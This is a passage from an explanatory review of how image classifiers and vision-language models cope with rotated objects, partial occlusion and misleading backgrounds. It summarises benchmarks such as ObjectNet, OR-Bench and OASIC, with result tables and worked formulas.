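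A person would make some of the winner's mistakes too, such as taking a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when its head was out of view. Others are harder to excuse, such as labelling a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, a cannon as a harp or guillotine, and a bicycle as a unicycle. It made almost no mistakes on the forklift from any side. An average over objects therefore hides large differences between them, and a penguin could be recognised as reliably as the forklift or as poorly as the cannon.

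The effect was much smaller on real objects. The same 38 networks labelled about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. The ordinary photographs came from ImageNetV2, a later test set built in the same way as ImageNet's own. Switching from the original test set to ImageNetV2 had lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, twice the drop from ImageNetV2 to CO3D. The CO3D test covers mostly yaw, however, because someone who walks around a chair never sees it from below or lying on its side.

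### Household objects in random poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected real photographs of the missing poses for *ObjectNet*, the test set on which fifty copies of ResNet-50 all did badly, as described above. They paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app offered each worker ten objects to choose from, then specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed the rotation. The box then stayed on the phone's screen so the worker could line up the object with it.

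The workers never saw an example picture, because an example might have led them to choose similar-looking objects. They could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers. Many of the rejected photographs were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object.

In some respects, the result is easier than ImageNet. The objects are mostly in the centre of the frame, little covers them, and many of the backgrounds are fairly plain. Even so, six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. Accuracy on both sets rose over those years, but the gap didn't close. (Scores of current models are a matter for the discussion of web-scale training.)

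Pose causes some of this drop, but how much is less clear than the paper suggests. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, by about 15 points between the best and worst camera angles, and by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. They ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged across classes. This method would produce a gap even if the settings made no difference, because chance alone would still put some setting first and another last.

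Each class has about 164 images, or about 55 for each camera angle, and ResNet-152's accuracy was 29%. By a rough calculation, if all conditions were equally hard, the best of three angles would still beat the worst by roughly 10 points by chance, and the best of four rooms would beat the worst by roughly 13. A good part of the reported 15 points could therefore be chance. The paper also states that accuracy mostly returns to its usual level when only the best conditions are counted, but choosing conditions by their results also lets chance inflate the accuracy. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points is unaffected because it does not depend on ranking the conditions.

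Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised a different objection. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, often close up, whereas a photograph taken in someone's kitchen also shows the objects around it. A classifier may then name the plate under a banana instead of the banana. Borji drew a box around the target object in each of the 18,574 images in the 113 shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

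Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points compared with the original figures. It rose by 20 to 30 points when Borji's own code was used for both versions, but his scores for the whole images were lower than the original ones, possibly because he did not average over altered copies of each picture. The most striking gain was for bananas, from 26.88% to 70.3%.

By the smaller estimate, cropping reduces a drop of 40 to 45 points to around 30. Borji calculated that adding even 25 points to the best original score would not close the gap with ImageNet. The comparison also favours ObjectNet, because he did not crop the ImageNet pictures, in which the object fills about a third of the frame on average. Cropping helps both by removing competing objects and by enlarging the target object. The remaining drop includes the effects of blur, poor light and unusual specimens as well as pose and camera angle, and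 neither paper separates them.

For comparison, Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary human accuracy of about 95%, from seven people. But these people had to say which objects were present in a scene, which is easier than giving the single label counted as correct. Borji looked through the images himself and judged that many are hard for people too, and that the ones people find easy tend to be easy for the networks.

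### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and machines on the same pictures. They rendered 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet classes without any background, each upright and in 180 random rotations. The winner of the 38-network comparison, an EfficientNet, labelled all the pictures. For each object, the researchers kept the upright view, one rotation that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and one that it had labelled incorrectly. EfficientNet had labelled every rotation of six objects correctly, so the final set contained 147 pictures.

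Each question offered two labels, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One label was correct. The other was the wrong label EfficientNet had given or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second-ranked label. For example, the labels for a stretcher in an awkward position were "stretcher" and "matchstick".

Twenty-four people each saw 49 pictures, one pose per object, for either 40 or 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture, to interrupt further processing of the image, and then the two labels appeared. The participants then went through the same pictures again without a time limit, taking two seconds per picture on average.

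The machines were five pure vision networks and seven vision-language models. The vision networks score 1,000 labels, but the researchers compared only the scores of the two on offer. Among the vision-language models, SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, chose the label that best matched the image. The other six, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, received the picture with a written question.

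| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
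| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people found the rotated objects no harder than the upright ones. The vision networks were perfect or nearly so on upright objects and lost about 30 points on rotated ones. They also did well on renderings within 10 degrees of upright, so the use of artificial pictures didn't cause the drop.

Because there were only two labels, the scores make the networks look better than they are. If a network knows the answer for a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its accuracy $a$ is

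$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 67.1% then means that about a third of the answers were correct without guessing, and 98.9% means that nearly all were. This correction is rough, since a network misled by the wrong label isn't guessing. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, which is possible because an answer outside the two options counted as wrong.

#### Did the choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage?

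Nearly half of the rotated pictures were included because a neural network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and other networks may fail on them for the same reasons. Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported results separately for the rotated pictures it had got right and those it had got wrong. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the first group and 54.2%, little better than guessing, on the second. People with unlimited time did equally well on both. On the first group, people scored close to 100%, and the best vision network, SWAG, reached 82%.

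The gap between people and networks therefore remains after the check, but it is smaller. EfficientNet's drop in the earlier study was 14.5 points, which the researchers take as its failure rate on random poses. If its failures had made up 14.5% of the rotated pictures instead of almost half, the five networks would have averaged about 76% rather than 67%. The comparison could still be biased because EfficientNet also supplied the wrong labels, and other networks may be more likely than people to choose a label that EfficientNet ranks second.

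#### What the extra time does for people

At 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%, about the same as SWAG's, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. By 150 milliseconds most of the loss had disappeared. Recognising an object in an odd position evidently takes people more processing than recognising an upright one. The paper suggests that the brain may need time to gather enough evidence, or that signals may have to pass back and forth between its visual areas, a process the noise would interrupt. People may also need to move their eyes, but that would happen too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds. A pure vision network passes each image through its layers once and takes no longer on a hard picture than on an easy one.

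It would be tempting to conclude that such a network resembles a person in a great hurry. The individual mistakes point the other way. To compare them, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so only agreement above that counts. The networks' mistakes matched each other significantly better than they matched the mistakes of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds.

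The examples suggest that the networks relied more on local detail and people more on overall structure. All five networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people mostly saw that its overall structure ruled this out. The networks recognized the jellyfish, probably from the fine pattern on its body, but people who saw one for only 40 milliseconds could confuse it with a lampshade. This fits the preference for texture over shape that Geirhos and colleagues found in older networks, but the evidence comes from a few pictures, and nobody varied the texture and structure of these objects separately.

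#### The exception

The two Gemini models did about as well on rotated objects as people with unlimited time, so by 2024 not every model failed on unusual poses. The reason for their success is uncertain. A vision-language model receives both labels before it answers and may be able to check each against the picture, as a person can. But GPT-4o and both Claude models also received both labels, and they did worse. Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on these very ones, since the 3D models were available online. Ollikka and colleagues say that too little is known about its training to decide. The result held when they swapped the order of the labels. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%, still far above the score of any vision network.

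### Recognising a rotated object and judging its rotation

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models, but most don't measure whether a model can name an object seen from an unusual viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested seven pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv3, a recent network trained on unlabelled images. Each network stored features of image patches from objects seen at known camera angles, then labelled every patch of a new view by comparing its features with the most similar stored ones. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the object, where 1 is perfect.

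With stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, DINOv3 scored 0.809 on the angles in between. With only the view at 0 degrees, it scored 0.773. CLIP fell from 0.755 to 0.701, and a network called TIPS fell from 0.667 to 0.462. For all seven networks, the first small change of angle lowered the score most, and the losses then levelled off. The features of the better networks are evidently fairly stable as the camera moves. But the test involved outlining objects of 15 kinds, which is a different task from choosing one name out of a thousand, and it included no view more than 90 degrees from the first.

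Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, asked vision-language models about the rotation itself. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. In most of its tasks a model sees two views of the same product and has to compare them. If the turntable stood at angles $a_1$ and $a_2$, the correct answer is

$$\theta = \min\big(|a_1 - a_2|,\; 360^\circ - |a_1 - a_2|\big)$$

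so that views at 350 and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart, not 340. Nothing in the benchmark requires the model to say what the product is.

The twelve models were good at noticing that something had turned, averaging 87.8%, with the best at almost 100%. They were bad at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, averaging 40.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, reached 53.1%. When three of the models had to give the exact angle, at least 91.8% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed the pictures. People got only 56.5% of the exact angles right, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 45 degrees for 30.

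The models contained more information about the angle than their answers reflected. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal features of three models, and it predicted the rough size of a turn more accurately than the models' own answers. Feeding that kind of information back to a model as text raised its average score on the benchmark by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

Models that misjudge an object's angle may still name the object correctly. A perfect classifier answers "penguin" at every angle, and it could do so without registering the angle. The same model can therefore score differently on *OR-Bench* and the two-label test. GPT-4o got 84.8% of the rotated objects right in the two-label test and 42.0% of the rough angles right in *OR-Bench*.

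*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) draws the same distinction for pictures turned upside down. The vision-language models it tested could recognise an upside-down picture, but they could not reliably predict from the original how the picture would look upside down. *PoseBench* (2026) tests whether the features of pretrained vision networks contain information about pose, and notes that almost none of the usual training objectives explicitly teach pose.

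## What happens when part of the object is covered?

A covering makes classification harder in two ways. A sweater removes evidence for "penguin" by hiding the belly, and its wool, stripes and outline add evidence for other labels. Together, these effects can cause an error that neither would cause alone, as in the invented scores for the dressed penguin.

Researchers usually add the covering by computer so that they know exactly how much it hides. Their choice of covering determines which harm they measure, because a plain grey patch mostly removes evidence, while a bush also adds evidence of its own. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) compared the two on photographs of cars, using a classifier trained on uncovered cars. Vegetation or rubble lowered its accuracy far more than flat grey did when the same share of the picture was hidden, so the extra errors must come from what the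 covering added.

How much a patterned covering lowers accuracy depends on the network. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) hid more than half of each object behind a box that was either black or zebra-striped. DeiT, a vision transformer, correctly classified 74.8% of the pictures with black boxes but only 35.9% of those with striped boxes. Swin, another transformer, classified 78.5% correctly with black boxes and 76.2% with striped ones. Zebra was one of the 23 labels in the test, so the stripes were evidence for a wrong label.

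Even a black patch isn't neutral for every network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered half of each ImageNet photograph with small black squares placed at random. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network processed the squares as part of the picture.

### Removing patches at random

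In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen squares, each the size of one transformer patch, in ImageNet's validation pictures. They tested two models of about the same size, ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and the transformer DeiT-S (22 million). With half the squares gone, DeiT-S was still right on 70% of the pictures, while ResNet-50 was right on 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. With 80% gone, DeiT models reached up to about 60%, and with 90% gone, the larger DeiT-B was right on 37%.

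The black squares themselves, rather than the missing evidence, must cause most of ResNet-50's collapse, because DeiT-S can usually classify a picture from the half that remains. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out, its answers changed much less often as squares disappeared. One solid covering is also far less harmful than many scattered ones. In the test by Kassaw and colleagues, ResNet-50 was right on 54.0% of the pictures in which a black box hid more than half of the object, where guessing would give about 4%. The 0.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well ResNet-50 would recognize a penguin behind a rock.

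### Why a transformer can lose most of its patches

In each layer of a transformer, the class token collects information from the patches as a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the information from patch $i$. The network computes a relevance score for each patch from the picture itself, and softmax turns these scores into the weights $a_i$. A black patch can get a low score, which leaves most of the weight to the visible patches. Suppose, for illustration, that every visible patch scores 3 and every black patch scores 0. The black patches then receive 5% of the weight when they make up half the picture, and about 30% when they make up 90% of it. ResNet-50 averages all positions equally before its last layer, which would give the black patches 50% and 90%. Its sliding windows also cross the borders of the black squares and respond to them as edges.

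Naseer and colleagues found signs of this in DeiT-B. Its early layers drew on the whole picture, and its later layers mostly on the uncovered parts. They also compared each network's final summary of a picture before and after removing half the squares. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

A transformer can go further and leave the covered patches out of the calculation, since each remaining patch has its own position code. When Jain and colleagues did this, their transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one. But someone has to specify which patches to drop, and an ordinary photograph, such as one of a penguin in a sweater, doesn't come with the covered patches marked.

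Training may account for part of the difference, because transformers usually learn from heavily altered copies of their training images. A fairer comparison comes from van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. They tested two versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a transformer, that both scored 34.8% on uncovered pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle. They then averaged each model's accuracy over all levels of covering, from none to complete, and divided by its accuracy on uncovered pictures. With one large grey area sliding in from the side, the transformer kept 74.8% and the convolutional network 72.2%. With "snow" made of grey dots one to three pixels wide, they kept 60.0% and 38.2%. So the transformer's advantage was large for small scattered coverings and slight for a single solid one. (The team ran each test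 once, on a few hundred pictures.)

Scattered coverings are still hard for transformers. For a stronger model in the same study, hiding 80% of the picture behind broad vertical bars lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, while hiding the same share behind thin streaks of "rain" lowered it by 60.2 points. Bars leave some patches entirely clear, but rain puts a little grey into almost every patch, leaving few clear ones for the model to use.

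The relative measure can fall even when a model's accuracy on covered pictures does not. When van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the final layer of one CLIP model on the vehicles, its accuracy on uncovered pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its snow score fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the accuracy by the snow score gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after. The retrained model was therefore no worse in snow, but its large gain on clear pictures had almost disappeared there.

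### People and models on real coverings

Kassaw and colleagues also tested real occlusion, using crops of animals and other objects from videos. They trained the models further on crops of uncovered objects only. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552 that excluded small and blurred images. They chose a broad category first and then a narrower one, so they didn't have to remember all 23 labels. The team left out the results of the two people who did worst relative to others on the same pictures.

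| | Uncovered | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, best version | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT, best version | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

People lost about 15 points between the first column and the last, so some of the information was gone. Swin and ResNet-50 each lost about 17. Swin was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on covered objects, but it was ahead by nearly as much on uncovered ones. This test did not reproduce the huge difference between the two kinds of network seen in the patch-removal test.

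In the last column, Swin scores 2.8 points lower than people. With 184 pictures per column, that is a difference of about five pictures, which is too few to establish that people are better at this task. On the full test set of about 26,000 pictures, including small and blurred ones, the same Swin model's score fell from 89.4% to 59.7%. Part of that drop probably comes from image quality, since the score fell much less on the filtered pictures.

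People had a clearer advantage when the covering was full of holes, like a fence. With 70 to 90% of the picture hidden, the gap between people and Swin was about nine points wider for grids and lines than for solid boxes. This result is based on five people and about 250 pictures.

People may do well here because they perceive a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it, which psychologists call amodal completion. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, cites an experiment in which VGG-16 showed no such completion. The brain also seems to need extra time, much as people did for rotated objects. According to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, responses that identify an object appear about 50 to 100 milliseconds later when something covers part of it.

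Newer models that take both images and text still have trouble with occlusion. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them questions about it, and the models did much worse than people. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. As with judging rotation, though, a model could fail such questions and still name the partly covered object.

### Compositional networks

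One remedy is to give the network an explicit way to detect that something is in front of the object. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the feature-computing layers of an ordinary convolutional network and replaces its final classifier.

The new classifier starts with a dictionary of parts, which the training procedure builds by grouping similar feature vectors. Many of the groups correspond to recognisable things, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. For each class, the model then learns which parts tend to appear at each position in the picture. It learns four of these templates per class, because the parts of a bus appear in different places when it is seen from the front and from the side. It also learns five models of coverings from photographs that contain none of the objects. These models have no fixed layout, since a covering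 can appear anywhere.

To classify a picture, the network compares two explanations at every position $i$. One is the score $E^m_{i,y}$ for class $y$ under template $m$, and the other is the score $O_i$ for a covering. It keeps the higher of the two, adds up the results and uses the best template:

$$s_y = \max_m \sum_i \max\big(E^m_{i,y},\, O_i\big)$$

The scores are logarithms of likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better. In an invented example with four positions, the sweater hides the penguin's belly:

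| Position | Penguin | Duck | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Belly | −13 | −6 | −5 |
| Flippers or wings | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Feet | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Total without the covering model | −17 | −16 | |
| Total with it | −9 | −15 | |

The covering model lowers the scores of both classes by 5 for the knitted belly, so the visible parts determine which class wins. Without this model, the belly counts so heavily against "penguin" that "duck" wins.

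To preserve this behaviour, training must combine the usual loss for wrong labels with terms that reward the model for explaining the features it finds, which makes the training partly generative. On a test with artificially covered vehicles, the full model averaged 94.1% accuracy. Without those terms it averaged 84.4%, barely above the 83.4% of ResNeXt, an ordinary network. The parts alone evidently don't help much if the model is trained only to tell the labels apart.

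The following results are for pictures with 60 to 80% of the object hidden.

| Test | ResNeXt | Compositional version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles behind pasted objects | 55.9% | 83.3% |
| Vehicles behind real objects | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| The same, after training with pasted coverings | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| 100 ImageNet classes behind pasted objects | 10.5% | 16.0% |

The gains on vehicles are large, and accuracy on uncovered pictures falls by at most about half a point. But the test with real coverings has only 73 pictures at this level, and the two networks differed by two pictures once both had trained with pasted coverings. On ImageNet classes, the comparison was with a ResNeXt trained on partly masked images. Both did badly on covered objects, and the compositional version scored about three points lower on uncovered ones (94.2% against 97.1%).

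CompositionalNet was also the worst model in Kassaw and colleagues' comparison, on both covered and uncovered objects. They suggest that their scenes and classes are more varied than the vehicles for which its designers mainly developed it. Animals may be particularly difficult, because a template has parts in fixed places and an animal can bend its neck or lift a wing. Kortylewski and colleagues expect improvements from better models of articulated objects such as animals.

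### OASIC

*OASIC* deals separately with the pattern the covering adds to the picture and the part of the object it hides. It removes the pattern, then chooses a classifier suited to how much of the object is still visible.

It begins by looking for anything unfamiliar. The system stores patch features from one typical, uncovered training picture of each class. It compares the patches of a new picture with this collection and gives each pixel an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Otsu's method, a standard way to split an image into two groups of pixels, then picks the threshold $t$ that maximises

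$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,\big[\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big]^2$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean scores. The system paints everything above the threshold grey. Otsu's method will find a threshold even if nothing covers the object, so the system may then paint over the least typical parts of the object itself.

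The system estimates how much is hidden by averaging all the anomaly scores. This estimate is accurate only if the scores are close to 0 on the object and close to 1 on the covering, but it only has to be good enough to choose one of eleven classifiers. Each classifier was trained on pictures with random grey areas up to a set maximum, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and tends to do best near that maximum. If the estimate is 0.62, the system chooses the classifier trained with up to 60% hidden. Because the system has painted the covering grey, the picture also resembles the ones this classifier was trained on.

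Gijzen and colleagues tested the method on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, using cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble to hide parts of the cars. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against the share of the car hidden. *OASIC* scored 23.7 points higher than the same network trained on uncovered cars, and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars behind vegetation. Masking and model selection each contributed to the gain.

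The search for the covering works less well when more of the car is hidden. As the hidden share rose from 20% to 80%, its AUROC (where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) fell from 95.6 to 66.8 for vegetation and from 94.4 to 58.4 for rubble. With 80% hidden by vegetation, a rival program set to look for vegetation did better, scoring 73.9, although the paper describes its own detector as consistently ahead. The method also requires training and storing eleven classifiers and running the detector on every picture.

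A different approach tries to restore what is missing. *PRISM* (Wang, Han and Zhang, 2026) describes a network that groups features into objects or parts, replaces each group with the closest stored prototype, and repeats this up to five times per stage. The paper's diagram shows a cat behind a tree, but its ImageNet tests use blank masks, so they measure how well the network recovers from missing evidence and provide little evidence about how it handles misleading patterns.

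### Would either remedy work on clothing?

Neither paper tests clothing, which differs from a rock or a bush because it follows the body's shape. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* points out that a visual system needs a way to assign each edge to the object or to whatever covers it. The outline of a tight sweater is also roughly the outline of the penguin, so it belongs to both.

A compositional network has to assign each position to either the object or a covering. It could treat the penguin's knitted belly as covered and still recognise the head and feet, as in the example above, but it would lose the outline wherever it decided that the sweater was a covering. If "sweater" is also on the list of labels, the network can do the reverse and treat the head and feet as coverings in front of a sweater. The answer then depends on which class explains more of the picture.

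For *OASIC*, the list of labels matters even more. If "sweater" isn't on it, the knitting will probably look unfamiliar and the system will paint it grey. That leaves the head, the feet and a grey shape much like a penguin's body, but the classifiers were trained on grey areas of random shape, whose outlines held nothing useful to learn. If "sweater" is on the list, the stored collection includes a typical sweater, so the knitting will look familiar and the system may leave it in the picture. The tests on cars could not reveal this problem, because the labels were types of car and did not include foliage, smoke or rubble.

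## How do backgrounds and clutter mislead a classifier?

The scenery around a penguin is evidence about what the bird is, and in ordinary photographs it is good evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that penguins outnumber ducks 20 to 1 among birds photographed on ice, and that ducks outnumber penguins 100 to 1 among birds photographed on ponds. If a bird's appearance doesn't depend on its surroundings once its species is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

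$$\frac{P(\text{penguin}\mid\text{bird},\text{scene})}{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{bird},\text{scene})}=\frac{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{penguin})}{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{duck})}\times\frac{P(\text{penguin}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{scene})}$$

Suppose a blurred bird's appearance favours "penguin" over "duck" by 10 to 1. An icy background raises those odds to 200 to 1, while a pond reverses them to 10 to 1 in favour of "duck". Guessing "duck" makes sense as long as ponds have their usual birds, but not at a zoo where penguins swim in a pond.

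If a sharp view of the animal puts the odds of "penguin" at 10,000 to 1, a pond in the background might reduce them only to 100 to 1. The background would therefore change an ideal classifier's answer only when the object is hard to make out. Real classifiers often give the background more influence than that.

### The same animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied this with wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes, and heat or movement triggers it, so no photographer chooses the shot. The team trained an Inception-v3 network on pictures of 15 kinds of animal from ten cameras in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine cameras that had supplied no training data. These are the error rates:

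| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in class frequencies probably doesn't explain the gap. The background can't fully explain it. Cropping out most of the background halves the errors, but the network still makes more than twice as many mistakes at new locations as at familiar ones. The crops keep a little of the background, the local lighting and the camera angle.

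Adding more training pictures from the same ten places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures and 83.4% with all of them. Finding the animals was easier than naming them, since an object detector's score fell only from about 77 to 71 at new locations. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed running a general animal detector first, then a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures to test how well models handle unfamiliar surroundings, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

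### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. In one test set, each new background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second set it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges from the cutting, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects the class of the background.

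The most accurate of the ImageNet-trained networks scored 96.8% on the original pictures, 85.4% with backgrounds from the same class and 77.6% with random ones. The mismatch between object and background therefore lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, less than the 11.4 points lost when the background was replaced with another from the same class. The mismatch lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points in the five networks trained on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points in five others trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could not fully explain this difference.

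The paper's better-known result is that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because the search could try many backgrounds and needed only one success. Still, certain insect backgrounds made the network answer "insect" for up to 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the pasting itself, so 35% is probably too high.

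Networks trained on randomly swapped backgrounds relied on them much less, and their accuracy on mismatched pictures rose by 17.3 points. They also did worse on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if they had given up a useful cue. (Giving rare backgrounds more weight in training is another possible remedy.)

### Measuring the mismatch

A random background may suit the object or clash with it completely. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built a test called ImageNet-OOC1k in which the mismatch varies in small steps. They took ImageNet validation pictures with known object outlines, removed the objects, had a program fill the holes with plausible scenery, and kept the 1,137 empty backgrounds that passed a visual check. The cut-outs formed a separate library of 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

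The main experiment used 260 of the backgrounds. The team pasted objects from every available class onto each background at random positions, with each object at most half the scene's width and half its height. This produced 953,862 pictures.

They define the distance between an object and a background as the distance between two classes, that of the pasted object and that of the object originally in the scene. Let $u_i$ be the list of weights that a classifier's last layer uses for label $i$. If two labels have similar weights, the same features raise both scores. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

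$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

If a classifier had only three features, with weights (3, 1, 2) for "penguin", (3, 1, 1) for "puffin" and (0, 2, −1) for "teapot", the cosine distance would be 0.03 from penguin to puffin and 1 from penguin to teapot. Bersch and colleagues calculated such distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the object classes from nearest to farthest for each background.

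All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, with falls ranging from 9 to 19 points depending on the model. The average fall was still 9.9 points after the researchers allowed for object size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out.

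They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when the objects appeared on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than in the original photographs, so the usual background does help. When only the background was left, six representative models still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce.

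The decline is an average, and some backgrounds show the opposite trend. Accuracy tended to fall with distance for 184 of the 260 backgrounds. For the other 76 it held steady or rose, and for 25 of those it rose strongly. The backgrounds with the steepest falls were mostly natural scenes, while those with weak or reversed trends were more often places such as roads, tables and rooms. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people are used to seeing many different things in a room but few in the sea, and that models may have learned the same. If so, an out-of-place object may be easier to classify in a room than in a natural scene, but they did not test this explanation. ObjectNet's differences between rooms can't test it either, because chance inflates them.

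### Which kind of distance matters?

The result might be circular, because the distances come from classifiers. Part of it does seem to follow from the arithmetic of the last layer. The labels "puffin" and "penguin" have similar weights, so scenery that raises the score for "puffin" will also raise the score for "penguin", but not for "teapot". This doesn't explain the size of the effect, or why it also appears in models that weren't used to define the distances. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points in 21 models from families that weren't used, compared with 15.4 points in the eight tested models that were.

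The researchers also derived distances from three networks pretrained without labels. They added a final layer to each network and trained only that layer on ImageNet labels. With these distances, the fall was 12.0 points.

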